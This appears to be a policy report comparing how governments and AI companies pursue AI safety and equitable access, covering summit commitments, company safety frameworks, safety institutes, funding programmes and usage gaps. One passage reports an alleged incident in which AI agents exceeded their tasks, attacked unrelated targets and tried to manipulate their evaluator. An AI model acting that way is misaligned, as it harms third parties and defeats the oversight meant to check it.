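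Because AI risks cross borders, the group reasons, no country can deal with them alone and many must cooperate. But some states use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain an advantage, which in the group's view leaves other countries less able and less willing to take part in safety work. The group wants all countries to have an equal chance to develop and apply AI, under governance centred on the United Nations. It describes China's principle as balancing development and safety, and mentions Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety.

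The argument has some merit, because a ministry that cannot get chips has less reason to help police their use, and its engineers get less practice with the systems they are supposed to evaluate. It also suits China well, as the main target of American chip controls. The group says that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. If that is right, the controls are unlikely to have shut countries out as much as the rest of the argument requires. China is also not committed only to the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues see as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure.

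India's slogan is "AI for all", and its argument is mainly about who benefits from AI. The New Delhi declaration starts from the premise that everyone must share in those benefits. By that standard, a very safe system that reaches only a tenth of the world's people has mostly failed. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) treats the summit as proof that global discussions of AI can include developing countries' priorities.

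Indian officials haven't dismissed safety, even though the declaration doesn't mention it. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, a government programme, said that everyone agrees on the need for safe AI and that the difficulty is building the tools and benchmarks, especially for multilingual settings. He spoke at the launch of a research network described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. India has also proposed a "techno-legal" framework that would build safeguards into models at the design stage. This approach treats safety as an engineering problem and leaves open who decides what a model must be safe enough to do, which is what troubles the Europeans.

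### "Capacity before compliance"

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, ended her speech in Geneva with the principle "capacity before compliance". She said that one set of rules for every country would be neither realistic nor fair, and asked for computing resources, technology partnerships and help with AI in local languages. A country without trained inspectors or testing laboratories cannot check whether a model meets a standard, so if it signs up to the standard, it takes on a duty it cannot perform.

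Hafid supported some regulation. In the same speech, she described an Indonesian rule that keeps children off high-risk digital platforms until they are 16, and said that platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. This restriction is tougher than anything in the summit declarations. Indonesia is evidently willing to regulate a harm that it understands and has the power to act on.

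African governments have gone further in redefining the terms. Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risks in the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. System-level risks cover bias and data protection. Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and the gap in access to AI itself. Risks to African values range from misinformation to the loss of indigenous knowledge. In their account, none of the four groups covers biological weapons or loss of human control.

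The African Union lists the access gap as a risk, so in its terms, delaying a new model for further tests could increase one risk while reducing another. In the terms used at Bletchley, the same delay might give up some access for some safety. The African Union's approach makes the trade-off harder to overlook, but it doesn't show how to settle it because the list doesn't rank the risks.

African ministers in Geneva had different priorities. Chad's minister called ethics the foundation of development's legitimacy rather than a barrier to it, and asked for cooperation that takes account of what each country can afford. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, was more concerned with markets. She complained that entrepreneurs struggle to expand when every country has different rules, and called for investment in infrastructure, skills and financing. Common rules would help address her complaint,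 but Kratsios wants each country to write its own.

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, sounded closer to the Americans when she asked for governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge". But she also proposed a multilateral network of sandboxes, where developers can try out AI under a regulator's eye, with common rules. She presented Chile as a supplier of critical minerals and renewable power, which gives it more bargaining power than most developing countries have. Her position can't be taken as Latin America's, since other governments in the region have different industries to protect.

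Governments have not split into fixed blocs over these positions. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Chile, El Salvador and the EU all joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. El Salvador's ambassador was then preparing to co-chair the UN Dialogue, the kind of global process that the US government says it rejects.

### What the UN consultation found

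Before the Geneva meeting, the UN invited written submissions and received more than 1,500. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that helped run the process, summarised them in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to place capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, from civil society, business, universities and the technical community, ranked safety first.

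The ITU's summary gives no figures for any group and no breakdown by region or income. "Most" implies that at least one other group put something else first, but the ITU does not name that group. "Ranked" may also mislead, because the consultation form let respondents choose up to four of seven themes without putting them in order. The "first" theme was probably the one respondents chose most often. A government that chose both capacity-building and safety would have counted towards both.

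The UN invited submissions through an open call, which IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes. The respondents selected themselves, so the submissions are not a representative survey of opinion. They came from people who knew about the call, had time to reply and thought a reply might do some good. Organisations that specialise in AI safety are likely to be over-represented. An organisation could also send its own submission and sign a coalition's.

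Another problem with comparing governments and other groups is that most UN members are developing countries, whereas companies and research institutes that follow AI policy are more common in rich ones. The governments' preference for capacity-building may therefore reflect which countries they represent rather than any difference between officials and citizens. Separating the two explanations would require comparing governments with other groups from the same countries.

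### Do developing countries care less about safety?

Two submissions allow that comparison on a very small scale. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, explained its choice of capacity-building, the wider implications of AI, human rights and open-source technology in *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Global South Alliance, which represents civil society, chose safety, wider implications, human rights and compatibility between different countries' rules in a written submission of April 2026.

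The organisation closer to governments chose capacity-building, the civil society alliance chose safety, and neither chose both. Two documents are weak evidence about the other 1,500, but they match the pattern that the ITU reported. Both come from the Global South, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply a split between rich and poor countries.

This evidence suggests that at least some developing countries care about safety, contrary to a common claim. The Global South Alliance wanted governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning uses that are unacceptable because they endanger human rights, democracy or society. It also asked for a shared understanding of how to implement moratoria on such systems. No summit declaration has gone that far. The alliance also worried about "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. In a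 second document, *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), it suggested dedicated funding for audit infrastructure in developing countries, which would serve both safety and capacity-building.

The South Centre is a better guide to governments' views. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it told the Geneva meeting that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. But it also appears to care about safety. It had asked the Dialogue to look for common baselines on safety and trust. It also complained that global discussions tend to play up AI's potential and minimise its downsides, and wanted the UN to hear from more critics.

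Both groups have doubts about "AI safety" as the early summits used the term. The Global South Alliance wanted to move beyond that "narrow focus" and base governance on lived realities rather than hypothetical future risks. The harms it listed included the exploitation of data labelers and threats to people's security where AI is already in use. Kratsios also complains about speculative risks, but he wants governments to concentrate on opportunities, whereas the alliance wants more regulation of present harms.

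Local knowledge is a good reason to take the alliance's concerns seriously. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch of the safety network that organisations in the Global South can spot risks that laboratory tests miss. A developer in California may never see how a clinic with one nurse and an unreliable connection uses a chatbot. Still, setting aside severe risks because they are hypothetical would be a mistake even from the South's point of view. Countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most if someone used AI to start a pandemic.

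Some groups would divide the cost among countries. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy. Every country shares the duty, but those that contributed more to the problem or have more resources must do more. For AI safety, this might mean that countries with frontier companies pay for most of the testing while all countries help decide what to test for. Indonesia and Chad would like the proposed split of costs, but any American administration that rejects global governance would find it difficult to accept shared decisions about testing.

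### The American proposals to slow down

At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex that she did not see why AI couldn't slow down (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Seven months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

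Amodei's main concern was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents allegedly went beyond their tasks, launched cyber activities against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them. It did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. The incident still weakens the American case from New Delhi, because an agent acting outside its instructions is no longer a purely speculative risk.

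The September essay proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, with some relief from antitrust law if necessary. Governments would then seek wider coordination, above all with China.

Amodei turned to legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the plan, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a model's risks before training, internal use or release, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable danger. Except for safety work, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one. Amodei would also have an expert agency stop models that pass certain capability thresholds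 without matching improvements in safety, but he did not specify the thresholds' values.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a parallel proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only once adequate safeguards exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's approach is still far too weak. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself in the hope of setting a good example.

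David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the September essay from the other side. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he responded "go ahead". He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission and don't need a suspension of antitrust law to "form a cartel". If they refused to act until they got the rules they wanted, he argued, people would know that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks applied the phrase to the November plan as well.

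Sacks would rather rely on product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harm that a product causes. The EU chose this approach too, with strict rules due to start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim and a company with enough money to pay, so it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

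The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. An agreement on pace among the leading companies could easily reduce competition, and a newcomer that reached the frontier would face inspections its rivals had already learned to handle. But the plan exempts smaller firms and leaves companies open to lawsuits. Its capability thresholds would also stop the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, which an incumbent would not normally want.

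Anthropic has partly taken up Sacks's challenge by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a law. Amodei answers the rest of the challenge by arguing that voluntary restraint fails if even one company ignores it. Who is right depends largely on how far ahead the leading companies are. If they are years ahead, they can wait on their own, as Sacks says. But Casper and Mindermann estimated that the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind, and if that is right, a long voluntary pause would mostly change who leads.

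Neither side offers much to countries that use AI but do not build frontier models. The international measures that Diario TI reports from Amodei's essays are coordination with China on safety, continued export controls on chips, and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These are measures for dealing with a rival, and they do not address the price of AI, its performance in smaller languages or poorer countries' lack of compute. Sacks's post mentions one foreign country, China, and only to say that it is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

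A slowdown would still affect these countries. If regulators blocked a release, hospitals in Kigali and Chicago would both wait for the new model, though they might get a safer product. Developers who adapt open-weight models could gain, since their systems would fall behind the newest models less quickly. But these countries would gain little say in governing AI. Amodei suggests that an expert body such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set the thresholds. That body would then decide which models are safe enough for users who, by Kratsios's figures, mostly live outside the United States.

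## What have governments agreed to do for all three aims, and what was delivered?

AI companies and government ministers both endorsed capability thresholds in Seoul in May 2024, before Dario Amodei called for them in 2026. The companies promised to publish their own thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025, and the ministers hoped to propose shared ones by then. The main promises on access came later and are harder to check because most had no deadline.

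### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure its models' severe risks and at what level it would consider those risks intolerable. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that these thresholds were due before the Paris summit. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. The text, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits companies to put staff and resources behind the framework and to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

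By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success, but anyone can check its count. Its tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

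METR checked the published policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights against theft, and conditions for stopping work. Only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, contain all nine. They are also the only ones with conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model, the strictest promise made in Seoul. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. So fewer than a third of the signatories had turned the strictest promise into a full written policy.

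Even a full policy is weak evidence of how a company will behave when a threshold would delay or prevent a launch. All 12 companies expect to revise their policies. This is reasonable while the science is immature, but it also lets a company change a threshold it is about to cross.

The gaps in the list matter for diplomacy. In 2024 the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* called it a world first that companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the same commitments. But none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework by the time of METR's count. They may still have tested their models for severe risks, but outsiders cannot check. Of the six companies without a published framework, all but Inflection have released open-weight models, which they cannot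 withdraw once others have downloaded them.

The commitments have had more success as a model for legislation. METR points to California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has companies define levels of severe risk. A large developer in California that ignores its framework now risks breaking the law, rather than only damaging its reputation as it would under the Seoul commitments.

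### The shared thresholds that never appeared

At the ministers' meeting in Seoul, countries agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI, according to the UK government. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to determine when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without adequate safeguards.

The governments do not seem to have published a joint proposal, either before Paris or since. Officials may have exchanged drafts, but companies and testers cannot apply thresholds they have not seen. The ministers had described the plan as an ambition, so they did not strictly break a promise. The plan was still the most specific intergovernmental safety work to come out of the first two summits.

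Companies have therefore set their own thresholds, and the passages METR quotes on biological weapons show how much these differ. OpenAI asks whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plot. Microsoft considers a model high-risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science degree making a known weapon, or to an expert making a new one.

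Whether a model is judged to add danger can depend on the baseline. Suppose a new model gives an attacker the same help as an open-weight model already available. The new model adds to the danger when compared with the tools of 2021, but someone applying Meta's word "uniquely" might conclude that it adds nothing. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, which is the problem that shared thresholds would have solved.

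Legislators haven't set common thresholds either, because both the Californian law and the European code leave companies to define their own. This also limits who can take part in governing AI. Ministers from Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed the Seoul statement and could have helped write common thresholds, but they have no role in writing a company's internal policy.

### The network of safety institutes

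Governments delivered the network of AI safety institutes they promised in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed there that their institutes would share information about models' abilities, limitations and risks. The UK government said the work would include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the network held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding mission statement, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

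The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, joined although it had not signed the leaders' agreement in Seoul. China and India are not members.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates its work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called the change a "re-focus" and linked the network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI. The summits changed their vocabulary in the same way, but the practical effect on the network may be small because testing was always the institutes' main work.

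The network finished its first guidance on best practice in 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the guidance is for independent organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results from different testers comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. Comparability matters because a small change in how testers prompt a model or score its answers can change the result, and governments can't recognise each other's tests without knowing what the testers did.

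Some of the members' papers would help a country with few specialists. The French institute advises testers who are short of time and computing power to decide first whose decision a test will inform, and what result would change that decision. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole system, such as a chatbot in the setting where people use it, rather than the model alone.

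The network promised to monitor harms and incidents, but it is less clear whether it does. Its public work is almost entirely about methods, apart from some joint tests of models in several languages, though a good deal may happen in private. Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold some details, such as test questions about chemical weapons and ways to defeat safeguards.

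Members also need access to the models, which membership in the network alone doesn't give them. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester in Nairobi can use the network's guidance but may have to wait for a model's public launch to apply it.

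China is building its own arrangements for evaluating AI models. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. If the two groups develop incompatible tests, countries that use both American and Chinese models will have to compare results that were not designed to be comparable.

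### The access programmes and their money

Announcements about access often mix up the money an organiser hopes to raise, the money donors have committed and the money spent. The table separates these amounts for the main programmes.

| Programme | Who is behind it | Money announced | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current AI** (Paris, 2025) | France, foundations and companies | More than $400 million committed; target of $2.5 billion over five years | Just starting in July 2026 |
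| **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI** (New Delhi, 2026) | 22 countries and international institutions | No known figure | None known |
| **American AI Exports Program** (new financing, 2026) | United States | Several financing programmes, without amounts | None known |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** (Shanghai, 2026) | China and other founding members | No known figure | None known |
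| **Global fund for AI** (proposed) | UN Secretary-General | Target of $3 billion | None known |

Current AI, the organisation that grew out of the public-interest AI platform launched in Paris, has gone furthest in raising money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the French government gave it €100 million to start. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also back it. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants to create a free public alternative to commercial AI. She calls the backers "funders" rather than investors because they expect no financial return.

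Current AI's commitments amount to about 16% of its five-year target, and it had only just begun to spend them 17 months after its launch. This is not necessarily a failure, because a new organisation needs time to hire staff and choose projects. In New Delhi, Current AI and India's language programme BHASHINI demonstrated a prototype handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions in several languages. They offered it to start-ups for further development.

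The New Delhi charter is a looser, voluntary framework for spreading basic AI resources and supporting innovation that suits local needs. It has less than a quarter as many supporting countries and institutions as the summit's main declaration. Its supporters may yet use it to share chips or data, but it does not commit any of them to a particular amount.

India has done more at home. Its national AI programme had made more than 38,000 specialised chips available by the time of the summit, and officials said another 20,000 would follow within weeks. This increased access to compute for India's own researchers and companies, but the charter has produced nothing comparable for users in other countries.

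The American AI Exports Program works mainly through trade. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced a new US Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. It also announced new financing through the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies, but gave no amounts. Under another initiative, the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of American technology it promotes.

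Export finance can widen access by letting a hospital, for example, pay over ten years for an AI system it could not afford outright. But the customer still has to pay, usually with interest, and the programme aims to sell American products. A country that wants to build its own models gains less from the programme than one that wants to use or adapt existing ones, unless it has a company strong enough to become an American partner.

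China has concentrated on building an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia were among the first to sign, on 16 July. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries. At least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University (2026).

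*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the project some international standing. The agreement has been signed, but the organisation needs staff, a budget and a programme before it can train engineers in Laos or provide computing time in Tanzania.

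China also published an action plan for AI cooperation in July. Tanner and colleagues say the plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, and was released with a collection of examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. The examples could help a ministry looking for a project to copy, but they are not evidence that China paid for the projects or that the plan caused them.

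Some governments accept offers from both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in late June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. Joining both is sensible for a country with no frontier AI company, because it may get better terms if both powers want its business. Kazakhstan's decision also suggests that neither initiative requires much of its members.

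The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least certain funding. In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building. Guterres later proposed a global AI fund and told the New Delhi summit that the fund's target was $3 billion. It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. But no government has to contribute, and the United States and China have each built programmes they control.

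Private investment is much larger. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI infrastructure, more than 36 times the target for the UN fund. If Reliance keeps its pledge, the investment may increase India's supply of compute more than all the diplomatic programmes together. It is much less likely to help countries whose markets are too small to attract a data centre.

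### New Delhi's attempts to serve both aims

The Trusted AI Commons, one of two New Delhi summit outcomes that combine safety with access, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that developers and regulators in any country can adapt. It had 22 partner countries before its formal launch. A regulator with five employees can't write a full set of safety tests from scratch, but it can adapt existing ones. Running the free tools and interpreting the results still requires specialists, so the Commons will help most in countries that already have some.

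Thirteen Indian and foreign AI developers also made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, which would help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to better evaluate their models in more languages and cultural settings.

Better evaluation in more languages serves both safety and equitable access. If a chatbot recognises a suicidal user in English but not in Marathi, it is less safe and less useful for Marathi speakers. The information on how AI is used could also show which countries and occupations it is not reaching.

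The New Delhi commitments are considerably weaker than those from Seoul. The Seoul companies had to publish a particular document by a set date, and they agreed in principle to stop if they couldn't control a severe risk. An analyst can count how many companies published the document and read how they plan to stop. In contrast, a company could claim to have honoured the New Delhi commitment on evaluation by testing its model in one extra language.

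The summit produced many other voluntary texts on subjects such as retraining workers and making AI more efficient, each supported by around 20 countries. India set a Guinness World Record by collecting more than 250,000 individual pledges of responsible AI use in 24 hours. With so many promises, governments and companies can easily find one they can keep without doing anything new.

### The UN Global Dialogue

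The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, put safety and access on the same agenda. CADE reports 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures, with more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, possibly because it counts registrations. By either count, the Dialogue represented far more of the world's governments than the safety institute network does.

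The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Each had its own plenary session, which gave every subject some time but also let a minister speak about computing power in one session without responding to what others said about safety in another. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

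El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors, who chaired the meeting, published their conclusions two months later, on 8 September. The 18-page summary is the chairs' own account, so governments did not have to agree on its wording. According to the UN Innovation Network, the chairs saw views converging in four areas. First, AI has great promise, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity. Second, lasting gaps in infrastructure, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Third, human rights need protection, with particular attention to children. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate and make their approaches compatible.

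None of the four areas explicitly covers severe risks from frontier models, even though the UN's scientific panel had just told the meeting that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' growing abilities. The closest is protecting children, which nearly every government supports. That is a good place to start, but agreeing on it doesn't settle what governments should do about a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

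Civil society groups had wanted much more. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the chairs to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted all AI development to start from a precautionary approach. Neither request is among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions also asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas and to settle changes to panels at least two weeks in advance.

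Observers disagree about what the Dialogue can achieve. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but is also its greatest difficulty, because every extra government makes it harder to agree on anything specific. EJIL: Talk! found that delegations were divided even over whether to mention human rights. The joint statement by the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention them. EJIL: Talk! concluded that universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access, was the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

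That conclusion is plausible, since developing countries want access and both the United States and China say they want to provide it. But the financial record shows that governments have funded access far less than their stated support for it would suggest.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to look for common understandings on the most important subjects. This may be their last chance to do so, because Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only that meeting, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. The panel's chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence. But the panel plans a briefing on how effective different governance instruments are, which could help participants in New York decide which kinds of promises are worth making.

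### Why safety and access usually sit in separate agreements

The most obvious reason for separate agreements is that different organisations have to act. Only a few companies can test a frontier model before release or stop its development, so the Seoul commitments were addressed to them. Computing centres, training and cheap loans need money from finance ministries, development banks or foundations. An agreement covering both safety and access would need all of these organisations to sign, and each would have a reason to object to the part meant for the others.

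Officials also specialise. Members of the safety institute network employ people who know how to test models, and Britain gave its institute an initial £100 million, but these testers don't run aid budgets. Export bank staff can judge whether a borrower will repay a loan but have no particular skill in judging whether a model is dangerous.

Separate texts are also easier to sign. A government that wants computing power but dislikes foreign inspections can join an access programme and ignore the safety agreements, while one that wants safety tests but has no money for aid can sign only the safety agreements. India's long list of voluntary outcomes made such choices very easy. It probably increased the number of signatures, but it also removed a chance to bargain, because a country can't trade a concession on safety for help with access if the two are negotiated separately.

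None of the access programmes appears to require recipients to accept safety duties. The United States announced work on standards for AI agents alongside its export programme, but to increase public confidence rather than as a condition of financing. The chairs of the UN Dialogue said that AI's promise depends on weighing its risks, but they did not make this a condition for receiving help.

The Seoul company commitments come closest to making access depend on safety. Under them, a company that can't make a model safe enough should withhold it from everyone, including people who would have used it well. But a company that decides its model is safe has no duty to offer it in Chad, make it work in Chadian Arabic or charge a price that a clinic there could pay.

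## What keeps people and countries from using and building AI?

Two billion people do not use the internet, so even a free, perfectly safe model would not reach most of them. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios blamed the focus on safety for isolating developing countries from the AI economy. Testing that claim requires knowing roughly how large the gaps in access are and what else causes them.

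### The gaps in connection and use

The count of people offline comes from the ITU (2026), which estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. A year earlier, the ITU had put the low-income figure at 23%, according to Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*. Growth probably doesn't account for all of the difference, because the ITU revises its estimates as new data arrive. Someone who checks messages on a slow phone also counts as an internet user but may struggle to use AI for work.

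The broadest comparison of AI use comes from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised data on what people do on Microsoft's own systems, then adjusts for how many people in each country have a device and how much they use phones. The table takes its 2025 figures from Microsoft (2026), its first-quarter 2026 figures from a later Microsoft report (2026), and its second-quarter 2026 figures from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

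| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in AI use between the global North and South. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed because AI use is growing at about the same rate in both groups. The South started from a much lower level and is not catching up.

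AI use in individual countries differs widely from these averages. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used AI. The rate was below 10% in some of the least developed countries in 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The United States ranked 21st in early 2026, at 31.3%, although it has most of the world's AI computing power. A country can evidently use AI widely without hosting much of the hardware.

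Microsoft's data on generative AI use cover Russia, Iran and parts of China poorly, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The estimates are probably less reliable in poor countries where most people go online by phone, because Microsoft has to infer more of what they do. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

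Figures from other AI companies are even harder to compare, because each company counts only its own users. Several report hundreds of millions of users, but adding these numbers would double-count anyone who uses two chatbots.

### What the UN panel found

The best starting point on the gap in building AI is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, just before the first Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members include eight from African countries, two from the United States and two from China. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members serve in a personal capacity, and their first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). They describe the preliminary report as a broad consensus, so individual members may not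 endorse every point.

The panel's most quoted finding is that the United States and China held about 90% of the AI compute in the world's 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) describes this more broadly, as 90% of the compute "behind the world's leading AI systems", but the figure leaves out secret clusters and many smaller ones. It also measures where the machines are rather than who can use them, since a company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia if it can pay and the law allows it.

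Model production is similarly concentrated. The panel cites figures showing that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The rest of the world had about 10% of the compute and produced 12% of these models. Deciding which models are notable is a judgement, and a useful small model, such as one that gives farmers advice in Swahili, might not be counted.

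Sub-Saharan Africa has an extreme shortage of compute. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the region has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. Its capacity is about a thirtieth of what an equal split by population would give it.

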